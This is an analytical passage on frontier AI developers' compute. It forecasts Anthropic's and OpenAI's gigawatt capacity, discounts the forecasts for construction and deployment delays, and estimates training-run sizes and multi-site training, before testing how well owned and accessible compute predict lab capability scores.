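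The $70.7 billion due by September 2027 is more useful for forecasting that year than any of these totals. Observer puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2026 at $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter, an annual rate of $39 billion. The $70.7 billion due is 1.8 times that rate.

At $10 billion per gigawatt-year, Anthropic was paying for about 3.9 GW in the third quarter and has committed to pay for an average of about 7 GW over the following year. The 7 GW figure is probably too high, because the money also covers things other than running chips, and some payments may come before the capacity does. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes an April 2026 memo in which OpenAI estimated that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8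 GW by the end of 2027. Those estimates imply an average of between 4 and 5 GW over the same twelve months. But OpenAI had a motive to guess low, and Anthropic has signed many contracts since.

Forecasts for later years rely even more on announcements. 22V Research (2026) used Anthropic's deals to project growth from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to over 30 GW by the end of the decade. It attributes 5 GW of demand in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028 to Broadcom's contracts with Anthropic, but acknowledges that the timing could be imprecise. Its 2 GW starting point is already well above the 1.4 GW that OpenAI estimated for the end of 2025.

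### What OpenAI plans

OpenAI states its plans in gigawatts, so they need no conversion from dollars. Quartz (2026) reports that, in the same memo, OpenAI expected to reach the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year and 30 GW by 2030. In the table, "low double digit" is taken to mean 10 to 13 GW, reached by the end of 2027.

| Period | Capacity (GW) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 to end of 2025 | 0.2 to 1.9 | 3.1-fold |
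| End of 2025 to end of 2027 | 1.9 to 10–13 | 2.3- to 2.6-fold |
| End of 2027 to end of 2030 | 10–13 to 30 | 1.3- to 1.4-fold |

On this reading, OpenAI plans to grow more slowly than before in percentage terms, but it would add far more gigawatts each year. If "within a year" means April 2027, its capacity would have to grow almost fourfold a year, faster than it has grown so far.

According to the memo, OpenAI had identified just over 8 GW of the planned 30 GW. A person familiar with the matter told Kim that the company had "line of sight" on another 14 GW, which left about 8 GW unaccounted for. Even if the identified 8 GW came on top of the existing 1.9 GW, OpenAI would need almost all of it running to reach 10 GW.

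In August, OpenAI also leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. The lease is for five times the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Smaller deals tend to have clearer dates. ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* reports that the cloud company TensorWave should give OpenAI access to the first part of a contracted 457 MW in the first half of 2027 and the full amount by early 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that a New Mexico site where Oracle will own the chips will have about 5.1 million H100e in the last quarter of 2028. That is nearly three times OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, but OpenAI can't use any of it to train a model in 2027 unless part of the site opens early.

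### Why capacity arrives late

Construction takes the longest. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the largest sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. A campus on which work begins in late 2026 might therefore open anywhere from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2030. Epoch AI's dates are approximate because it infers them partly from satellite images and permits, which may lag behind events.

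Analysts disagree about how many projects are running late. SynMax, which analyses satellite images, judged about 40% of the US data centers due in 2026 to be at risk of running more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies involved deny it. Sightline Climate separately estimated that only about 5 GW of the roughly 12 GW due in the US that year was under construction, but SemiAnalysis disputes this, saying the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than that.

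SynMax's other work suggests that the most important question is whether construction has started. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), a review of 138 projects, reports that build times had fallen by five months for projects that break ground. But listed companies have announced over 50 GW of new US capacity by 2030, and construction hasn't started on much of it. *Datacenter Delays Are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* calls timing projections for such sites "guesswork".

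Many sites are waiting for electricity. Anthropic's prospectus lists permits, grid connections, litigation and equipment shortages as risks, but companies list nearly everything that could go wrong in a prospectus. The company's reported $3.4 billion commitment to gas-fired generators is better evidence that it doesn't expect to rely on the grid alone. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission also sees a problem, and in June 2026 it ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users.

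Financing has been less of an obstacle so far. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's chips and data centers, and investors committed much of it before the company's revenue surged in 2026. About $15.2 billion of the debt was for five data center projects with 1.43 GW of IT power. Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of the debt for TPUs, but investors also lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

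That conclusion is less certain for the later years of Anthropic's contracts. UA.News reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines on 30 September. That is about a sixth of its commitments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company could go bankrupt if it bought compute for tenfold yearly growth and grew only fivefold.

Contracts can also fall through before construction. In August 2026, TensorWave agreed to lease up to 650 MW at a Texas campus from Fermi, the campus's developer. The companies missed their deadline for closing the deal, and Fermi ended it. Fermi then signed an unnamed hyperscaler for 600 MW at the same campus. Failures like this may leave an AI developer without capacity it expected while hardly changing the world's total.

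Even when the building is ready, chips take time to install and test. Nscale can't bill Anthropic for hardware that Anthropic hasn't accepted, so faulty chips would delay both the bill and the compute. If a fleet grows steadily, this deployment lag has the following effect:

share in operation = (growth per year)^(−delay in years)

The world's AI chip capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, 79% of the capacity sold is in operation if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, and 62% if they take two quarters. The 62% figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025.

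The formula works for any delay that affects a whole plan. The table gives the share of planned capacity that a developer would have on the planned date.

| Planned growth per year | 3 months late | 6 months late | 12 months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 92% | 85% | 71% |
| 2-fold | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 2.3-fold | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 3-fold | 76% | 58% | 33% |

### Did earlier promises come true?

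There seems to be no systematic public record of how much compute developers announced and how much they later received. Anthropic's October 2025 deal with Google allows a partial comparison. Associated Press' *Anthropic inks multibillion-dollar deal with Google for AI chips* (2025) reported that Anthropic expected the deal to bring "well over a gigawatt" online in 2026.

By August 2026, the first racks from the $34.5 billion TPU financing were going into service. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Epoch AI expected them to have paid out around $24 billion, or 70%, by summer 2027. If these are the chips Anthropic had in mind, a substantial part of the gigawatt will arrive after 2026. But the 2025 deal may also include TPUs Anthropic rents through Google's cloud, which wouldn't appear in this financing. The evidence therefore suggests some delay, but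 doesn't establish how much.

### Discounting at one, two and four years

A forecast for one year ahead should start from the capacity that suppliers have scheduled for that date at sites already under construction. It seems reasonable to assume a delay of three to six months, given SynMax's findings and the usual deployment lag. For a developer that plans to grow 2.3-fold a year, this delay lowers the forecast capacity by between a fifth and a third. OpenAI's 10 GW at the end of 2027 would become about 6.6 to 8.1 GW. A developer can also end up with more capacity than forecast by renting sites that already exist, as Anthropic did from SpaceX.

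Two years out, delays in power, construction and installation have had more time to accumulate. If capacity is meant to double each year, a six-month delay leaves a developer with 71% of the capacity planned for that date, and a twelve-month delay leaves 50%. Planned capacity at sites where construction has not started needs a much larger discount, because many of those sites could not open within two years even if everything went well.

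Over four years, delay matters less than whether the contracts survive and what the developer signs next. OpenAI's plan for 2030 is 30 GW. The 8 GW it had identified by April is about a quarter of that, and the 14 GW in its line of sight would bring the total to about three-quarters. Half the plan is a reasonable but weak central guess. Anthropic's minimum purchases almost quintupled in the first six months of 2026, so today's contracts could also greatly understate what a developer will be able to use.

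## How much compute can a developer put into one training run?

The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100e for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 30% utilisation. At the H100's 8-bit peak, this gives:

100,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.30 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP

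At the 16-bit peak, which is half as high, the total would be about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

These inputs are fairly typical. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* also assumes 30% utilisation, and notes that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3 and Grok 3 each took around 100 days to train. But utilisation in Epoch AI's database ranges from 17% to 55%, which would put the 8-bit total between 2.6 × 10^26 and 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

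OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, about 1.74 million H100e, could have produced 8.0 × 10^27 FLOP at 8-bit precision or 4.0 × 10^27 at 16-bit in the same 90 days. The largest run Epoch AI knew of when it wrote the article, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI had enough chips for a run 8 to 16 times as large, but most of them were in use for other work.

### Customers, experiments and other runs

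Serving customers took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, which left roughly 870,000 H100e for R&D. In 2024, it took about a quarter of the company's compute spending, $1.8 billion out of $6.8 billion. Epoch AI reports that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training.

Most R&D compute doesn't go to final training runs. In 2024, they took an estimated tenth or so of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. That estimate is based on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which would put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $2 billion for research compute and $5 billion for all R&D compute. If the cost was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and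 the share of final runs about 8%. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of training the models OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025. For most of them, it estimated the training FLOP and converted that into dollars. It had better evidence about the cluster used for GPT-4.5, so it based that estimate on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives roughly $400 million, so GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the $500 million that Epoch AI attributes to final training runs.

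The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released about a quarter later.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
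| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the company's total still includes research on them. Z.ai's disclosed spending leaves out hardware it owns, so its true share may be a little lower than the table shows. A company behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, since it can copy what worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

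These figures are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

If a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute went to final runs in late 2025, that would be 87,000 H100e, enough for about 4.0 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at the 8-bit peak. But a tenth is an average over a year, and a developer can concentrate its chips on one run for a few months. GPT-4.5 probably trained from May to September 2024. In the middle of that year, OpenAI had about 200,000 H100e based on its power figures, or over 300,000 based on its spending. The run therefore used between a tenth and a half of OpenAI's chips while it lasted.

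A developer also needs its chips for other training runs. Within about a year, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, a smaller version of GPT-4o, the video model Sora Turbo and several reasoning models. Epoch AI calculates that a lab with a million H100e could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized runs at once. A developer can pause smaller runs to make room for a big one, but that delays their results.

### Chips that can't easily share a run

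Even chips that are free at the same time may not be able to work on the same model. In standard training, each chip handles part of the model or part of the data, and all the chips must exchange results before any of them can start the next step, so one slow chip delays the rest. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that this method assumes identical chips, very fast connections and a stable pool of hardware.

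Anthropic probably loses the most compute to this problem. Its Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia chips run at different speeds and need different software. The Project Rainier campus in Indiana, its largest known pool of one chip type at one site, had around 40% of its compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips, but those also differ in speed. A GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so if both had the same amount of work in each step, the GB200 would be idle more than half the time.

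Larger runs also lose a greater share of their work to hardware failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, simulates a cluster in which each chip fails about once a year, a deliberately harsh assumption. It modifies standard training so that it can drop broken machines and carry on with the rest. With 150,000 chips, the cluster did 88% of the useful work it could have done without failures. With 1.2 million, it did 58%, so eight times as many chips did only about 5.3 times as much work. The formula treats utilisation and the number of chips as separate inputs, but a larger run may well have lower utilisation.

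### Meta's largest disclosed runs

Meta is one of the few companies for which every step from owned chips to a single training run has at least a rough figure. All the figures below come from Epoch AI, and the first three are central estimates for the end of 2024.

| Chips | H100e |
|---|---|
| Owned by Meta | 829,000 |
| In operation | 562,000 |
| Available to Meta's AI lab | 248,000 |
| Cluster for frontier models | 100,000 |
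| Used to train Llama 4 Behemoth | 32,000 |
| Used to train Llama 3 405B | 16,000 |

The number of chips available to the lab is very uncertain, between 124,000 and 480,000, but Behemoth used about a third of the cluster and about 4% of the chips Meta owned. Llama 3 405B used only 2%, although Meta trained it earlier in 2024, when the company owned fewer chips.

If Llama 3 405B trained for 100 days at 30% of the 16-bit peak, the formula gives about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is around twice the size of GPT-4's run, according to Epoch AI. For Behemoth, one can use a common rule of thumb:

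training compute ≈ 6 × parameters active per token × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that the model processes. Behemoth used 288 billion of its 2 trillion parameters for each token and trained on over 30 trillion tokens, so the run took at least 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 30% of their 16-bit peak, 32,000 H100s would need about two months to do that much computation. The whole cluster could have done three times as much computation in the same period.

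### Training across several sites

A training run can use more compute than any one data center has if the sites exchange results quickly enough. The simplest way is to give each site a full copy of the model and a share of each batch of training data. Each site calculates how the parameters should change, and the sites combine their results into one update for every copy. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar method on a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centers 1,000 km apart.

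Epoch AI calculated whether the method could work for a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's. It imagined 23 sites in the eastern United States with a total of 10 GW, joined by 4,800 km of fibre. The sites could exchange results less often if they used larger batches, but beyond a certain size a larger batch hardly improves each update. To finish in 100 days, the sites would have to process a batch about every 5 seconds.

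Signals would need 24 milliseconds to travel through the fibre. Sending the data would take another 190 milliseconds if each link carried 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Exchanging data would add at most five days to the run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

This calculation describes a network that nobody has built. Epoch AI itself expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power, because long links require more engineering and add points of failure. A future training method might also need closer communication than distant sites allow.

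Some companies are already preparing for training runs across distant sites. Microsoft has linked data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart according to GeekWire. Each is designed to hold hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, and even 200,000 GB200s would equal about 500,000 H100s. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) argues that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility, and says the network also connects to older supercomputers. But it's an announcement from a company that sells this capacity, and it doesn't name any model trained across both sites.

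GPT-4.5 may be an earlier case of multi-site training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses it as an example of a run that one company coordinated across many sites, and Grok 3 as an example of a run at one site. Epoch AI's estimate of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for GPT-4.5 draws on evidence about one Microsoft site in Arizona, so it could be too low if other sites contributed.

Looser methods need much less communication. In one called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining it with the others. Decoupled DiLoCo, the method in Google's 2026 paper, also lets the groups keep training without waiting for each other. Each group sends its changes piece by piece, and a central program merges whatever has arrived and sends back the result. A group that breaks down can catch up later. In the simulation with 1.2 million chips, this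 raised useful work from 58% to 88% while needing about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

The method also makes it easier to mix chips. The researchers combined two types of TPU, with the slowest groups 18% behind the fastest, and added further differences in speed. When every group had to wait for the others, the system did 84% of its possible work. With Decoupled DiLoCo it did 100%, and the resulting models got similar test scores. In another experiment, the researchers borrowed extra chips for part of the run, as a developer might do at night when fewer customers need them. With up to four times the original number of chips, training time fell by 38%, compared with 20% for the standard method.

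The models in these experiments had at most 9 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over ordinary links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Behemoth had over 160 times as many parameters as that model. The researchers found that the method compares better with standard training as models grow, but frontier models are far larger than any they tested.

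Results elsewhere have been worse. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) used a related method to train a small model on three different supercomputers. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained in one place. According to the paper, the value of such training is operational for now, because it lets researchers use scattered capacity that would otherwise be hard to combine. A developer could thus increase a run's total FLOP by adding distant chips and still end up with a worse model.

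### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes after the main phase of training. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so a distant site can do it with only a recent copy of the model, and can send back text and scores instead of updates to every parameter. Older chips, or chips of a different type, can also do this work.

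Epoch AI expects generating RL attempts and synthetic data to take much of the compute in very large runs, and considers this work easier to spread across sites than the main phase of training. As its share of the compute grows, the size of the largest single site limits the whole run less.

The extra chips contribute less arithmetic than their ratings suggest, though, because inference usually has lower utilisation. For RL, Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5% to 20% in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in the appendix. At 5% to 20%, the 100,000 H100e in the example would perform between 0.8 and 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, instead of 4.6 × 10^26.

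RL also makes it harder to decide which compute belongs to a run. Denain and Wu count all of a model's own training, including RL, as part of the final run, but count synthetic data generation as other R&D. They therefore include chips that generate answers for RL but exclude chips that generate training data for the same model, even though the two may be doing almost identical work. Counting both might bring a developer's single-run compute close to that of its whole R&D fleet.

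### Why outsiders rarely know the size of a run

A developer's largest run so far may be much smaller than the largest it could manage. Until GPT-5, OpenAI trained each new generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the last. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had more compute by then. Meta trained Behemoth on a third of a cluster, perhaps also by choice, or perhaps because of technical problems it didn't disclose. A larger run leaves less compute for experiments and for serving customers, so a developer may choose a smaller one even when nothing prevents the larger run.

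If a company publishes a model's parameters and training tokens, outsiders can estimate the compute used in the main training phase with the rule used for Behemoth. The leading closed developers seldom publish either number, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on their training compute since early 2025. The estimate for GPT-4.5 has unusually strong evidence behind it, including satellite images. Even so, if the chips ran at 30% of their 16-bit peak, the estimate's ranges for the number of chips and days of training give a total between 0.9 and 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Satellite images can help show how many chips a building might hold, but not how many models those chips are training.

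## Which compute figure best predicts a developer's capability?

Outsiders can rarely measure a developer's largest training run, so they tend to judge its prospects by the whole company's compute. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ranked five labs this way and put Google first, followed by xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. It credited Google with custom chips, massive internal capacity and no dependence on cloud companies. But the same analysis named Anthropic, which it ranked last in compute, as the leader in model quality, so either compute matters less than people think or the ranking uses the wrong figure.

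### How compute might lead to capability

Training compute is the figure most directly linked to capability. Under the scaling laws that researchers have measured since 2020, a model's error falls by a roughly constant percentage each time its training compute doubles. Other things being equal, the developer with the largest training run should get the best model.

Developers with equal compute seldom have equal knowledge of data, model designs and training methods. They learn this largely from experiments, and testing whether an idea still works at scale can take a lot of compute. Final training runs took only 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. Most of the other spending can improve a model only through what researchers learn from it or the data they generate with it.

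Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, combine training and experiments in one model. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from the research group METR. It is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

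C is training compute, E is compute for experiments, and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply the value of training compute. F is a function that the researchers don't specify in advance. A higher λ means that extra experiments help more, and a higher β means that improvements get harder to find as A rises. If experiments grow at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of R&D compute, and F is a power law, the result is simple:

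growth of time horizon = constant × growth of R&D compute

On a log scale, a lab's compute growth rate halves when it drops from fourfold to twofold a year. The time horizon would then also grow half as fast.

On this model, R&D compute best predicts a developer's capability. For most labs, outsiders can estimate only accessible compute, which also includes the chips that serve customers and so can misrepresent the gap in R&D compute between developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, so about 60% went to R&D, compared with half at OpenAI. If the same shares applied to each company's chips at the end of the year, Anthropic would have had about 720,000 H100e for R&D and OpenAI about 870,000. Anthropic would then have had about 82% of OpenAI's R&D compute, although it had only 68% of OpenAI's total compute.

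Contracted compute can't improve a model until it is delivered. In an April 2026 memo to investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", OpenAI argued from planned gigawatts that its lead over Anthropic was widening, Kim reported. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's capability index than any OpenAI model at the time. Planned gigawatts were a poor predictor of that result, though the memo may still prove right about later models.

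### What owners gain

Owning compute can be cheaper than renting it. Epoch AI infers from SemiAnalysis's cost estimates that Google's compute costs less than half as much as renting Nvidia chips from a cloud company. A dollar would therefore buy at least twice as much compute for DeepMind as for OpenAI.

But Google can rent its chips to other companies. Each chip it gives to DeepMind costs it the rent a customer would have paid, which may be far more than the cost of running the chip. Google's low costs help DeepMind only if they lead Google to give it more chips, and those chips already count in DeepMind's accessible compute.

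Owners also have a more secure supply, which should matter most in a shortage because they don't have to bid for the chips they use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the number of tokens the world's chips can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seems to be growing about tenfold. By May 2026, the hourly price of using a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that even record spending on data centers wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand.

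The same shortage gives owners a reason to rent out their chips. SpaceX agreed to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. The deal didn't change how many chips SpaceX owned. But if Anthropic had taken over Colossus 1 at the end of 2025, its accessible compute would have been 23% higher and SpaceXAI's about 45% lower.

### How much compute explains

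Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from that of skill. The researchers, who work at MIT, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one, they recorded its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and calculated its training compute from its parameters and training tokens. They then estimated this equation:

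log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log10(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the score and its distance from 100%. The period effect captures progress that the whole field shares. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", is whatever lets one company get more than others from the same compute. The remainder is specific to each model. Ten times as much training compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

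Compute explained 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models, and 45% across the 122 models from major developers. Developer effects explained 14% to 34%, depending on which models the researchers included, and shared progress explained 3% to 10%. Between 32% and 47% remained unexplained.

Compute matters much more when the study compares the best models from different periods, Llama 2 70B from the first and GPT-4.5 from the last.

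| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by the field | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 |
| Effects particular to each model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) By this method, compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

The figure for GPT-4.5 is doubtful, though. The study puts its training compute at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP and relies on estimates from the website LifeArchitect for large closed models. Evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster suggests 0.9 to 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, at most about a tenth of that. If the true figure is a tenth and the rest of the equation stays the same, compute would still account for most of the gain (2.1 of the 2.5 points), though no longer more than all of it. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without LifeArchitect's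 estimates, and scale remained the main source of progress at the frontier.

This doesn't mean that compute explains 80% or 90% of the difference between today's leading labs. Training compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold in the study's data, but the five labs' accessible compute differed by less than threefold at the end of 2025. If their training runs differed by 2.8-fold, the equation implies that the largest would score about 85% where the smallest scored 80%. Efficiency varied far more. Even after the researchers accounted for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile made 41 times better use of its compute than one at the 10th, so a lab could make up for a threefold compute disadvantage with one unusually efficient run.

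The developer effects don't show which of the five labs has the most skill. In the main estimates, xAI is about 13 times as efficient as small developers, OpenAI 10 times, Anthropic 9, Google 6 and Meta 5. But the estimates for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are so imprecise that their true advantage could be zero. The estimates also depend on the sample. When it includes only the larger models of major developers, xAI's advantage over Meta grows from less than threefold to about fiftyfold.

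The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, for lack of data on the compute used for answering. When the researchers added ten such models, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Reasoning models now dominate the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its capability index have risen by 14 points a year since these models appeared, compared with 6 points a year before. The new method seems to have made a large difference, so the 88% may be too high for 2026.

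### Does compute also produce better algorithms?

If compute helps researchers discover better algorithms, studies like this one credit some of its effect to skill or shared progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many efficiency gains also depend on the scale of compute, so they have helped large developers more than small ones. It attributes only a minor share of the total to improvements that work equally well at every scale.

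It is less clear how far good researchers can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gets opposite answers from two models. In the first, labour and research compute are strong substitutes, so a talented team could make up for a shortage of chips. The second assumes that useful experiments must grow along with frontier AI models, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute.

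*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this evidence inconclusive. It proposes that labs randomly assign different amounts of staff and compute to their research teams and compare the results. Since that would be expensive, it also suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Until someone collects such data, the effect of R&D compute on algorithms remains plausible but unmeasured.

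### A small test with five labs

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. The table compares each lab's compute at the end of 2025 with its best model's ECI score in the 1 September 2026 edition. A parent company's chips count as owned by its lab.

| Lab | Owned (million H100e) | Accessible (million H100e) | Best model and release month | ECI (90% interval) |
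|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Almost none | 1.19 | Claude Fable 5, June | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |
| OpenAI | Almost none | 1.74 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) |
| Google DeepMind | 4.98 | 1.58 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) |
| SpaceXAI | At least 0.55 | About 0.6 | Grok 4.6, August | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.31 | 1.00 | Muse Spark 1.2, August | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) |

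Ranking labs by owned compute puts OpenAI and Anthropic last, although they have the two best models. One way to score a ranking is to compare the labs in pairs and check whether the one with more compute has the better model. OpenAI and Anthropic are tied on owned compute, and it orders only two of the other nine pairs correctly. Accessible compute orders seven of all ten pairs correctly. It wrongly places OpenAI and DeepMind above Anthropic, and Meta above SpaceXAI.

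Some of these pairs are too close on the index to rank with confidence. The clearest gap is the 4.6 points between OpenAI and DeepMind, which separates the top two labs from the other three. Of the six pairs with one lab on each side of that gap, accessible compute ranks five correctly and owned compute ranks none correctly.

The models also came out at different times. GPT-5.5 Pro appeared more than three months before the best models from DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta, and frontier scores rose in the meantime. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.6 points above the frontier trend for its release date, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.5 points above, and the other three scored 7 to 9 points below. By this measure OpenAI comes first, and accessible compute correctly predicts the order of eight of the ten pairs of developers. The trend after June is an extrapolation.

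Five labs are too few to prove much, since a random ranking would get at least seven of ten pairs right about a quarter of the time. The compute estimates are uncertain enough that DeepMind, rather than OpenAI, may have had the most compute. They are also several months older than the models, and labs were adding chips quickly. Google's best model belongs to its cheaper Flash line, so its score may understate what the company could build.

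The Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, gives a different result. In March 2026, Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Accessible compute correctly predicts the order of only one of the six pairs of labs, and owned compute predicts two of the five it can rank. But the scores are so close that voters would prefer the first lab's model to the fourth's only about 53% of the time.

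An index based on tests agrees better with the ECI. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) scored OpenAI's best new model at 59 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 56, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 at 54 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 51.

The test weakly supports accessible compute. The case against owned compute is stronger because, apart from the test result, much of the compute Google and Meta own goes to cloud customers, advertising and other uses that don't improve their labs' models.

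### Successful labs can buy more compute

The ranking compares compute at the end of 2025 with models from 2026, so the models can't have caused the differences in compute. But earlier successes could have, because good models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for chips. A talented research team might therefore cause both a lab's large chip fleet and its good models.

Revenue from successful models can quickly pay for more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its compute spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next. A comparison of Anthropic's compute and capability in late 2026 would therefore partly reflect the success of its earlier models.

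Investors can also fund compute before a lab succeeds. The largest labs plan infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits, as Epoch AI points out, so investors are paying for it because they expect future revenue. Even then, they presumably favour labs whose models already look promising.

Model families provide better evidence that training compute itself causes improvement. Whitfill and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. Within each family, the models with more training compute had longer time horizons. A common slope with different starting levels explained about 91% of the variation across 30 data points. Adjusting for models trained on too much or too little data for their size raised this to 95%.

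Revenue can't explain the pattern, because one company trained all the models in each family. But the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The test also covers only training compute, and no comparable experiment measures the effect of a lab's whole R&D fleet.

### Labs that do well with less

The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model scored 157.3 on the ECI, slightly above the best models from DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta. The Epoch AI estimates used here don't cover Moonshot's compute, but Chinese developers generally have much less than the leading American labs. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

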